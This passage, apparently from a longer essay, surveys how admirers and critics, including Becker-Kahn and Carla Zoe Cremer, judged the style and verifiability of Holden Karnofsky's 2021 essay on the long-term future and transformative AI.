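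Becker-Kahn adds that vague writing attracts less criticism than it deserves, because a critic must first clarify it, and few people will do that for work they consider poor. Readers may then take the lack of criticism as a sign of quality. Karnofsky had once drawn the opposite conclusion from the silence of AI experts, but silence was weak evidence in both cases.

### What admirers and critics made of the same style

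The essay's style was a large part of its appeal on LessWrong, which featured it. The curator wrote that the essay had helped him with his "out-there beliefs". Another admirer called it the best reference for the idea behind most of his life plans and daily actions. He praised it as approachable and charitable to critics, and as a good post to send to outsiders because it wouldn't make them defensive, though he wouldn't want most posts to aim for that. These qualities worried Becker-Kahn, who would have been embarrassed to recommend the series to a skeptical academic.

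One favorable reviewer there unintentionally supported his warning about blurred claims. The reviewer wrote that the essay had persuaded him that the world as we know it is unsustainable. He then effectively withdrew the review, partly because he had confused the essay, which is about the galaxy, with *This Can't Go On*, whose argument about economic growth had convinced him.

Another reader of Karnofsky on LessWrong objected that the argument depends on many assumptions that seem solid today, such as that we know the laws of physics almost completely and that they are the same everywhere. He thought that when an estimate conflicts with all previous history, people should doubt the assumptions for which they have no direct evidence.

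The harshest criticism came from outside the forums, in Carla Zoe Cremer's Vox article *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). Cremer, an Oxford student who did research on risk, wrote it after the collapse of businesses owned by Sam Bankman-Fried, a major funder of effective altruism. She said that the movement's leading figures have "often incomprehensible fantasies about the future" that followers consider too brilliant to fully grasp, and gave Karnofsky's blog as her example. In an EA Forum thread that Milan Griffes (2023) started about the article, the commenter JWS replied that the blog was really clear, whether or not one agreed with it. Griffes also found Cremer's description uncharitable, but thought she might have had in mind Karnofsky's own descriptions of his thesis as radically unfamiliar, too wild to take seriously and "wacky". If so, she based her criticism on the same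 language that Becker-Kahn thought would disarm skeptics.

Calling the 2021 essay "incomprehensible" is unfair, since readers can easily follow its main point. Cremer's account of how criticism works in the movement is more relevant. She and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote a paper criticizing the field that studies existential risk, and she says some effective altruists urged them not to publish it because it might cost their institutions donations. She also reports a dozen private messages from people who thanked her for speaking up or admitted they were afraid to. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, was one of the field's main funders, so the shortage of public criticism from within the field is weak evidence of the quality of his arguments. However, Becker-Kahn lists Open Philanthropy among the organizations that supported him while he was writing his critique.

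Cremer's most important objection is that futurism "decouples arguments from verification". Someone who is wrong about how an action will affect people 300 years from now will never find out, and neither will their donors. This is certainly true of claims about who will govern the galaxy, but less true of the forecast of transformative AI, since people will know by 2100 whether it was right, and researchers can already measure how much of their work AI does. People could check only part of the claim that such AI would settle humanity's future. Some outcomes, such as a takeover, would be obvious within years, but nobody could confirm a permanent lock-in of values until long afterwards. Cremer recommends leaving such judgments to larger and more varied groups, which she says tend to make better choices than a few like-minded people.
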